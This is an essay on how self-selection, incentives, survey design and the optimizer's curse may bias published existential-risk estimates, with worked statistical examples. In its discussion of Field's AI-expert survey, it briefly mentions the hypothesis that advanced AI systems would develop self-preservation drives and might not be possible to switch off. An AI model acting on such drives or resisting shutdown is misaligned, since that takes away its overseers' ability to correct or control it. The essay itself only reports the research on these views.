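# Selection effects and biases in who produces existential risk estimates

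## Who estimates existential risk, and where can bias enter?

Existential risk estimates are figures for the chance that humanity will die out, or permanently lose its long-term prospects, within some period such as a century. People have calculated or guessed them for nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, physics experiments, artificial intelligence, and all of these combined. The estimates vary widely. Aird's (2020) public database of published figures lists the astronomer Martin Rees giving our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century, and the philosopher William MacAskill putting the century's existential risk at about 1%. Only a small number of people produce such figures, many of them have talked to one another at length, and critics suspect that most were frightened of these risks before they estimated them. If the critics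 are right, the published numbers are probably too high. But the group can also lose its most worried members, which would make the numbers too low.

The usual definition, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), is that an existential risk threatens humanity with early extinction or with the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists three other kinds of existential risk. Humanity could stagnate forever, reach a high level of technology in a dismal and irreparable form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin itself. The word "early" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, our species must end some day, if only through the heat death of the universe, and nobody should count that as a catastrophe to prevent.

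Forecasting studies also use a lower threshold, the global catastrophe, meaning an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent tyranny might be existential without killing enough people to meet the threshold. People who give different numbers have therefore often answered different questions. Rees's even odds were about civilisation, which could fall without everyone dying. Yet Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of the published figures, count him among those who estimated the overall probability of human extinction.

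### Why nobody can check the numbers

Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about 70 of the 100 days to which they gave a 70% chance of rain, but extinction forecasts can't be tested this way. Carl Sagan, quoted by Beard and colleagues, said that apocalyptic predictions are not open to experimental verification, "at least not more than once". Betting doesn't help either. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) explains in a footnote that only a fool would bet on extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings. The forecasting platform Metaculus still runs a question on it and asks users to answer in good faith. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, saw their advantage shrink considerably on questions more than twelve months ahead, and extinction questions typically run to 2100.

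Bostrom uses the record of impacts and eruptions, together with humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, to argue that natural hazards are very unlikely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. Engineered viruses and advanced AI have no such history. Even with good data, an estimate can depend heavily on the analyst's choices. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls closely follow a statistical curve, and extended the curve to the death of everyone on Earth. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously, because the extrapolation runs seven orders of magnitude past the data and a slight bend in the curve would cut the result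 a thousandfold.

Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model as the virologist Ron Fouchier to estimate the risk that a laboratory accident in influenza research would start a pandemic. According to Beard and colleagues, their estimates differed from his by more than seven orders of magnitude. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a moratorium on the research, which Fouchier himself conducted.

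Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument, including all the sources on AI. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) concludes that such a number is backed only by a reputation, so readers end up trusting the source instead of the method. That would go too far for asteroids, but it is a fair description of the AI figures in the review, and readers who can't check a number will naturally ask who produced it.

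### Who gives the numbers

Some of the best-known estimates come from books. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Researchers at institutes devoted to the subject supply many more estimates. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford surveyed attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction before 2100 was 19%. Specialists in one hazard tend to estimate only that hazard, as R. W. Decker did when he estimated how often supervolcanoes erupt.

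The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 collected forecasts from superforecasters and from domain experts, people chosen for their professional knowledge of a hazard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of global catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 20% and 6%.

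Other estimates come from scientists who answer surveys but haven't made a career of studying existential risk. A 2023 survey reached 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them answered a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given very large numbers. Company insiders sometimes give their estimates directly to the public. In September 2026 Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. The figure soon made headlines, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

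The government example is the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British Treasury. It needed a probability of extinction to set its discount rate, the rate at which it marked down benefits to future people. Beard and colleagues include the figure in their review, but Aird leaves it out on the ground that nobody meant it as an estimate. The public mostly describes the risk in words rather than numbers. About two-thirds of respondents to a September 2026 poll saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

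### From a belief to a cited number

A microbiology student might come to think that an engineered virus could end humanity, or that it couldn't. Her view becomes a cited estimate only if she takes up the subject, stays in it, is asked for a number, gives one, and publishes it, and if other people then quote it. Some people drop out at each stage, and those who do aren't a random sample.

Someone who thinks the danger is negligible will probably work on something else, so the field loses low estimates. Critics have this filter in mind when they call the estimators self-selected believers. Its strength depends on what people believed when they entered the field, which is an empirical question. The field also loses some high estimates, because some people who would have given them avoid the subject. titotal mentions this tendency to avoid distressing information, known as the ostrich effect.

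Who leaves depends a lot on the employer. At an institute that exists to reduce existential risk, someone who decides after two years that the risk is tiny has little reason to stay. At a company that builds the hazardous technology, worried employees have more reason to leave. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A survey of Anthropic's staff the following week would not have included him, but it would have included the colleague with the "more than 10%" figure, who still worked there, so departures remove only some of the worried staff from such a survey.

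Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. The 19% estimate came from people at a conference on global catastrophic risks, which a geneticist who had never thought about the subject would not have attended. Respondents can also select themselves. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had been asked nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists self-selection among the likely reasons, but the Harvard question also had an extra qualifier and offered bands instead of a blank to fill in, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. A survey of a professional society's members would probably lean the other way, because it would miss people whose worry had led them to leave the profession.

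Experts may also refuse to give estimates. When Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, surveyed experts on when machines would match human abilities, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Refusals like this remove sceptics from the average and skew it towards belief. David Manheim met similar resistance from infectious disease experts, who tended to reject the idea that a natural disease could kill a billion people. When he asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, and what properties such a disease would need, he eventually got useful answers with a fair amount of agreement, though one expert held out. An emailed form would presumably have lost more of them.

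Those same experts would not let Manheim quote them, because they thought that even discussing such events put their reputations at risk. Their numbers were therefore printed without names, and Manheim's study was still unpublished when Beard and colleagues wrote. Martin Hellman, who estimated the chance of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events, openly chose his evidence to avoid looking "alarmist". Coxon, who was in a position to know, says that executives and senior researchers at AI companies choose their words in the press to sound sensible, though this is one man's account. All of these pressures push the published number below the private one.

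Selection also affects which estimates get quoted. Existential risk researchers widely cite Decker's estimate, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often think it pessimistic. For AI, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, keeps a list of people's p(doom), the insider term for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes its figures from that list, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, links to it for news readers. The list is not necessarily slanted, but campaigners decide who is on it.

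Estimates can lose their caveats when they are repeated. Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Paul Christiano's figure of about 10% is in Aird's database, but he said in the interview where he gave it that he had made it up. Dates can change too. The Anthropic researcher wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk's column, which tries to debunk the number, changes this to "by 2030".

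Estimates that get quoted influence later ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models a question that researchers had answered in a survey. The models' median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. Nobody picked the models for their pessimism, but they learned from text that people had chosen to publish and repeat, so their agreement is weak evidence of anything beyond what that text says.

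### Four things that look alike

Specialists in a hazard often give higher risk estimates than outsiders. This could be a selection effect, in which people who are already worried are more likely to study the hazard, or a learning effect, in which studying it raises their estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, which fits both explanations. A single survey can't distinguish between them without establishing what respondents thought before they studied the subject.

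It matters which, because a learning effect is not in itself a bias. If a dermatologist is more worried about a mole than its owner is, nobody marks her down for having been to medical school. (What people learn in a small community can be lopsided, of course, and then the learning carries the lopsidedness with it.)

Incentives affect the estimate a person reports. Hellman stayed in the field and published his estimate, but he lowered it because of how it would look. Two people with the same private belief can publish different numbers if their employers, funders or colleagues reward different ones. Incentives are easy to confuse with selection because they also affect who is able to stay in a field, but they can distort estimates even when nobody leaves.

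Errors of judgement can bias estimates even when the sample is unfiltered and nobody has a motive to skew the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, it gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen, and adds that the percentage format may have had its own anchor, since people rarely meet percentages below 1 in everyday life. Other errors have a clearer direction. Normalcy bias, the expectation that things will go on as usual, makes estimates too low. False modesty makes them too high. titotal imagines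 a man who knows nothing about the Yellowstone volcano, feels that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't erupt, and so gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption in fifty years, when the scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000.

A broader sample would help with selection. It would do nothing about the lightning example, and it might dilute whatever the specialists had learned.

Observation selection is a different problem. Nobody can look back on a past in which humanity died out, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This problem affects every estimator, so asking different people does not correct it.

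## Are the people who publish estimates self-selected believers?

The charge of self-selection goes back at least to 2010, when users of LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, argued about whether to trust organisations founded to prevent catastrophe. One user reasoned that such organisations form among the people with the highest estimates of doom, which makes them very bad sources on how likely doom is. Another user thought his reasoning was mostly bogus but agreed that self-selection biased these organisations and that one of course had to consult other sources too.

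Ten years later, Michael Aird said much the same about his own collection. In the post announcing it, *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), he warns that the estimators are typically people who were especially concerned about existential risk, and so arguably "selected for" above-average pessimism. He adds that many of the figures are little more than quick guesses, and that it's often hard to tell what they are estimates of. On the spreadsheet's front sheet, he also doubts that the estimates are very independent. He notes that the 2008 conference survey, the source of the 19% figure he expected most of his readers to have seen, seems to have had only 13 respondents.

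In a forum discussion the same year, he described a second filter, applied by the audience. Another user had said that he only started paying attention to people once they had shown they could reason seriously about weird futures, and that he couldn't think of anyone who had done so and put the risk under about 10%. Aird replied that he had never shown he could reason seriously about tax policy, because he thought the long-term future mattered more, and a tax enthusiast could dismiss his priorities because he hadn't. Similarly, a person with excellent judgement who concluded that the future will probably go well, or that nobody can do much about it, wouldn't spend years proving they could reason about it.

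With the two filters combined, the claim doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or careless. Even if informed people's guesses scatter evenly around the true figure, most of the low guessers never join the field. A reader who comes across one of their estimates reasonably sets it aside because the person hasn't studied the matter. The average she ends up with is therefore too high.

The field does contain people with low estimates, which weakens the claim somewhat. Aird gave the other user examples. Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 1% or less, and respondents at the 2008 conference gave a median of 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI. Aird also listed higher estimates, from Buck Shlegeris (50%) and Stuart Armstrong (33–50%). Self-selection need not exclude people like Garfinkel, because someone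 who thinks extinction very unlikely can still have an excellent reason to work on it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Aird didn't think the bias called for a massive correction, and said he would still listen to the specialists first. He also doubted that most outsiders hold a low estimate, since many have no number in mind and might casually call extinction likely one day and find the idea crazy the next.

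Self-selection matters most for hazards such as AI and engineered pandemics, where estimates rest largely on judgement. Where there is good evidence, as with large asteroids, it hardly matters whether the astronomer was already prone to worry. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate the need for evidence by imagining an announcement that there is an 80% chance aliens will land within ten years. They point out that anyone would ask to see the evidence.

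### Worried first, or worried later?

Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, while most other philosophers don't. Perhaps the specialists understand the arguments better. Few atheists worry about this difference, because they assume many of the specialists were religious before they became philosophers.

The first explanation, which existential risk researchers can give themselves, is that they studied the risks and what they found worried them. Some well-known cases fit. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades building neural networks before he began to warn the public about them in 2023, so fear of AI is not what drew him to the field. Yoshua Bengio's story is similar. But Yann LeCun, who also understands neural networks and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with both of them, thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, as Field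 notes in the introduction to his survey. The well-known cases may also be unrepresentative, because newspapers report it when a scientist changes his mind but not when he keeps the same view.

If selection fully explains researchers' high estimates, newcomers should arrive with high estimates and keep them. If learning does, they should arrive with roughly the views of other educated people and grow more worried over their first few years. The best test would study people who didn't choose their subject, such as officials and journalists assigned to a hazard. They should end up about as worried as the volunteers if learning explains the estimates, and stay roughly where they started if selection does. It would also help to compare people who leave the field with those who stay. Those who leave should be less worried if the field keeps only believers, and about as worried if people leave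 for ordinary reasons, such as pay or a partner's job.

Even if researchers' risk estimates rise after they enter the field, the rise could come from motivated reasoning rather than new evidence. titotal suggests that AI safety researchers may be motivated to believe the risk is high, because then their work would be saving humanity instead of solving technical software problems.

It is also odd for the study of a subject to reliably make people more worried. A careful reasoner who gives a hazard a 10% chance of being real should expect a full investigation, if one were possible, to reassure her nine times out of ten. If she could predict that a month of reading would raise her estimate, she should raise it now. So a defender of the learning account has to hold either that beginners' estimates are predictably too low or that the reading list is biased. The first is plausible for people who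 have barely thought about the question. It's harder to believe of a professor of machine learning, although she may have barely thought about it too.

(The same arithmetic affects which hazards keep their researchers worried. When investigators can settle a question, they will mostly settle it reassuringly, as astronomers did by finding the large asteroids and working out that none is due to hit us this century. The people who are still alarmed will tend to be the ones studying hazards that nobody can settle.)

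Even the point at which someone enters the field is unclear. Aird believes that the 2008 survey played a role in his own move into the field. If so, he was already worried when he arrived, as the critics would expect, but he had become worried by reading an estimate that 13 people at a conference had supplied. This is one person's tentative recollection, but it suggests that asking new recruits for their estimates on their first day would miss some of the learning, because it happened before they joined.

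### Does knowing more go with worrying more?

Field's survey is the one people cite for the learning account, and he leans toward that account himself. Most of the 111 AI experts who answered had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He asked them how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. The better people knew this idea, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

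Another idea was scalable oversight, methods for controlling systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Of the respondents who knew it fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group was small, and 15% of it is about four people.

Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The data can't support that conclusion, because people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety.

 

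Familiarity with safety terms is also not a neutral measure of knowledge. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than the rest about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity with concepts such as Markov random fields, a standard statistical model on Field's list.

The pattern is starker when the answers are broken down by profession. The figures are average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means an AI system better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

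| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

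Field puts the safety researchers' share at 9.3%. The shares he gives for the four career groups fit a total of 86 people, which would include eight safety researchers. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most came through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, which also funded the study. The gap of 1.7 points on a five-point scale is probably real, but seven people, mostly from one programme, can't represent the whole profession.

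In the last row, the three groups nearly agree about self-preservation, a central step in the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. They disagree more about how close AGI is and whether the danger is overstated. This counts somewhat against the idea that safety researchers are worried because they have learned this argument and the others haven't. But the groups also differ over existing methods, which is an ordinary technical disagreement and could explain much of the rest.

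Field also ran a small experiment, which matters more here because the participants didn't choose what they read. A computer assigned each of them one of four short passages. Three were warnings: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned machines, the technologist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future of AI. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings didn't clearly raise it more than the WIRED article did.

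Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for two years in a research group. Still, if people were sceptical mostly because they hadn't heard the arguments, reading one should have had some effect. Some sceptics had clearly understood what they read. One objected that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics.

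Longer exposure doesn't seem to be much better at changing the minds of people who already have a view. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few XPT participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading one another. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. Learning about neural networks shouldn't make anyone more afraid of nuclear war, so this looks like a temperament people had before they learned about AI. A more charitable explanation is that they have a general view of how fragile civilisation is and apply it to every risk, but they could have held that view beforehand too.

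### An evening at Harvard

Beginners are easier to persuade, judging by the Harvard event of March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped to write up a test of his own persuasiveness.

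About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Their mean estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the effect because people chose among seven bands, the study used the middle of each band, and the median moved up one band.

The less people had heard about the subject, the more likely they were to move up. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the 31 with moderate familiarity, twelve moved up and three moved down. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven moved up and one moved down. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that two people are not a trend, and these experts were people at a book talk whose expertise was self-reported.

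This partly fits the learning account, since the newcomers became more worried after hearing arguments that the others already knew. But on that account, the people who already knew the arguments should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Before the talk, familiarity had no significant relation to people's estimates. Afterwards the least familiar were the most worried, which is the reverse of Field's pattern. Perhaps the effect of a first talk wears off, or later reading supplies the counterarguments, but nobody polled the audience again to find out. There was also no comparison group that didn't hear the talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll.

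Selection had a more visible effect, and it came before Soares spoke. Newcomers who attend a talk with that title presumably find the title believable. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Earlier polls with exactly the same wording found 70% agreement among American voters in 2023 and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of the difference must come from how much AI improved in those two or three years, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

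None of this evidence is about professional estimators, and people who buy tickets to a frightening talk differ from people who write reports on pandemics. As an analogy, it supports the critics on what people believe before they hear the arguments, and the researchers on whether the arguments can change the minds of people new to them.

Selection also affects the groups that critics use for comparison. A generalist forecaster who becomes convinced that AI will probably kill everyone may well leave forecasting to work on AI safety, which makes the remaining forecasters less worried on average. People who think AI is likely to be catastrophic may also avoid a career in building it, which Kestin and Soares give as a reason why surveys of AI researchers could underestimate the risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers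 may have leaned towards alarm, but for that to be true, the bias towards alarm would have had to outweigh the opposite effect of career choice.

### The white male effect

The field also filters people by traits other than belief. Cremer and Kemp (2021), who work in the field themselves, complain in *Democratising Risk* that a powerful and unrepresentative minority has shaped its leading approach. By most accounts, existential risk researchers are disproportionately white, male and from rich countries, and research on the psychology of risk gives some reason to think that such a group would underestimate danger.

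Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) surveyed Americans by telephone and found that white men rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did. Psychologists call this the white male effect. If it also applies to extinction risk, a field made up mostly of white men would produce lower estimates than a more mixed one.

There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over. The survey asked people to rate familiar health dangers, and no one knows whether the same gap exists for the probability of human extinction. An earlier American survey by some of the same researchers found that most of the difference came from about 30% of white men, who thought nearly everything was very safe. They tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of the authorities than other people. Men who think nearly everything is very safe are unlikely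 to apply for jobs at an institute that tries to prevent human extinction, so the men who do apply probably aren't the ones who produce the effect.

The field's demographics are also a small problem for the self-selection claim. If alarm were the main thing that drew people in, and white men are on average the least easily alarmed, the field should have fewer of them than it does. Much of the recruitment must have another explanation, most likely the philosophy and computer science departments, and the friendships within them, that many of these researchers came from. Those circles were full of white men long before anyone in them worried about extinction.

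## How far can selection alone move a published number?

Nobody has good data on how strongly the field filters people by belief, but we can calculate how much a filter of a given strength would matter. Suppose a thousand people know enough about some hazard to put a sensible probability on its wiping out humanity this century. Their median estimate is 0.1%, and the logarithms of their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of one power of ten, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 0.01% and 1%. If only people with estimates above 1% worry enough to enter the field and publish, that leaves 159 people, the top 16%.

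The average of the top 16% of a bell curve lies 1.525 standard deviations above its middle. This is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share of people beyond it, or 0.242 divided by 0.159. One standard deviation here is a factor of ten, so the published estimates centre on about 3.3%, which is 33 times the middle person's estimate. The 3.3% is a geometric mean, which averages the powers of ten, because a few very high answers would dominate an ordinary average.

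In this example nobody lied, and the 159 people who published reasoned no worse than the 841 who did not. A reader of everything in print would find 159 thoughtful people who all gave estimates above 1%, and would reasonably mistake that for a consensus.

A filter this sharp is unrealistic, since the real field includes people like Ben Garfinkel, whose estimate is 1% or less. Suppose instead that anyone might publish, and that the chance of doing so doubles with each tenfold rise in the estimate. Someone who says 10% is then four times as likely to publish as someone who says 0.1%. Let x be the estimate in powers of ten, and let it follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The published distribution is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2s²) times 2 to the power x. Completing the square shows that this is another bell curve of the same width, with mean m + s² ln 2. If s is 1, the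 mean rises by 0.69 powers of ten, a factor of about 5, so the centre of the published estimates moves from 0.1% to 0.5%.

The gentle filter is also harder to detect, because the estimates that pass it still form an ordinary bell curve, only shifted. The sharp filter leaves an abrupt cutoff at 1% that anyone plotting the estimates would notice.

A number passes through several stages of selection before anyone quotes it, and their effects multiply. If entering the field and getting quoted each favour high estimates by this much, the combined factor is 24, and a third such stage raises it to 120. Stages can also offset each other. If worries about reputation halve the chance of publishing with each tenfold rise in the estimate, they exactly cancel one stage that doubles the chance of selection over the same rise.

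How far selection can move a published number depends mostly on how widely opinions vary. For a well-measured hazard, informed people might typically differ by only a quarter, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a tenth of a power of ten. The doubling filter then raises the published middle by less than 2%, and even publishing only the top 16% raises it by about 40%. With a standard deviation of two powers of ten, the same filters raise it by factors of about 590 and 1,100. So selection distorts published numbers most where evidence is weakest. Opinions on some questions vary at least that widely. For example, titotal shows that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within the next five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

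All these factors measure distance from the middle of informed opinion, which could itself be wrong. If most informed people underestimate a hazard, selecting for worried people brings the published number closer to the truth.

Working backwards from a published number is much harder, because it requires knowing both how steep the filter is and how widely the unpublished opinions vary. Surveys have a milder version of this problem, since their organisers can count the people who didn't answer and set bounds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%, admits in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that the people he discusses it with most are heavily selected for concern. He expects this to affect his thinking in ways that are hard to correct for. In the XPT, domain experts gave 6% and superforecasters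 gave 1%. The doubling filter produces a gap of about this size with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The whole gap could therefore come from a mild filter, but it could also come from the experts knowing more.

### Picking the hazard instead of the person

The same thing happens when one person judges many hazards and everyone else hears only about the one they rate highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

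The option that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that is actually best, and a true value no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the error for the actual best option, which averages zero. So the estimate for the option that looks best is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler's examples, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), start with options that are all equally good. With three such options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and with ten by 1.54. If the options are extinction hazards and the errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten, the highest of ten estimates is typically about 35 times too high.

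The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the one with the highest estimate then tends to be the best, but it weakens more slowly than the original paper implied. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. With three options one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed.

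Ranking can still be the right way to choose. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the person choosing overestimates what the chosen option is worth but isn't making bad decisions. He agrees with a reader that the winner's curse, in which the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the costs, has a similar structure.

Companies that run online experiments see the same bias when they pick the best-performing version and judge its effect from the same data. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), the bias grows with noise and with a stricter selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Similarly, the lowest estimates on a list tend to be too low. *Irrational Exuberance* (2019) describes an investor who buys only bonds with an estimated default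 risk of 0.1%. The estimates are unbiased across all bonds, but 0.4% of hers default. By the same logic, the hazards that estimators dismissed as negligible are probably, on average, somewhat worse than they think.

### A top threat 60,000 times too high

titotal applied the curse to extinction in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). In the simulation, a researcher examines 100 threats. The computer draws each threat's true probability from a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few very large ones, starting at 1 in 10 million. It then multiplies each by a random error with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, so about a third of the estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 100. The researcher ranks the results and looks at the top one.

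In a typical run, the top threat seems to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, but its true chance is about one in a million. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate is a factor of 60,000. One run produced a list that titotal thinks would fit in on an effective altruist forum. The top threat on it was estimated at 6.64%, but its true probability was 0.00002%.

The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle. Here each standard deviation of error is a factor of 100, so the largest overestimate is about a factor of 100,000. The true risks differ by much less than that, so the threat with the highest estimate is usually one of the most overestimated.

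The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the inputs. It is about a thousandfold with 10 threats and about a millionfold with 1,000. Each extra power of ten in the standard deviation of the errors multiplies it by roughly 100. Even when the researcher typically underestimates every threat a thousandfold, the estimate for the top threat is still at least ten times too high. titotal found that choosing every input to weaken the curse can produce an underestimate, while choosing every input to strengthen it gives a trillionfold overestimate.

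In another run, half the threats were "grounded", with errors of one power of ten, and half were "speculative", with errors of two powers of ten. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal compares this with Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. If Ord thought his AI figure was much less certain than his nuclear one, titotal argues, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the bigger threat.

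### Do the assumptions hold?

The power law is the weakest assumption, and titotal says that if the argument is wrong, this is the most likely reason. The simulation needs the probabilities of different kinds of disaster, and there is no obvious reason for these to follow a power law. The case for it is that earthquakes, war deaths and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but each of those power laws describes the sizes of events of a single kind.

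Half of the simulated threats have true probabilities between 1 and 2 in 10 million, and only one in 100,000 exceeds 1%. A list of 100 therefore contains a threat with a true probability above 1% about once in a thousand runs. A forum user called Jack_S objected that the model rules out high-probability threats by assumption, which is nearly right. The model can't be evidence against a 1% risk from AI because its starting assumptions make such risks extremely rare.

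Another user, dan.pandori, thought the result came entirely from assuming a much too narrow range of true risks and probably too wide a range of errors. titotal reran the model with a longer tail of true risks and errors of 1.5 powers of ten. The median overestimate fell but was still more than 100-fold.

If the true risks also follow a bell curve in powers of ten, the top threat on a list of 100 has an expected error of 2.5e²/√(e² + t²) powers of ten, where e is the standard deviation of the errors and t is that of the true risks. The table converts this error into factors, ignoring the 100% limit on estimates.

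| Spread of errors (powers of ten) | True risks spread by 0.5 | True risks spread by 1 | True risks spread by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 170 | 60 | 13 |
| 2 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 3,500 |

In titotal's main run, the true risks have a spread of 0.43, which is just off the left of the bottom row. A critic who thinks that hazards differ enormously and that careful people are usually right to within a factor of ten is in the middle of the right-hand column, where the curse inflates estimates by a factor of 13. Correcting for even that large a factor would only lower a 10% estimate to a little under 1%.

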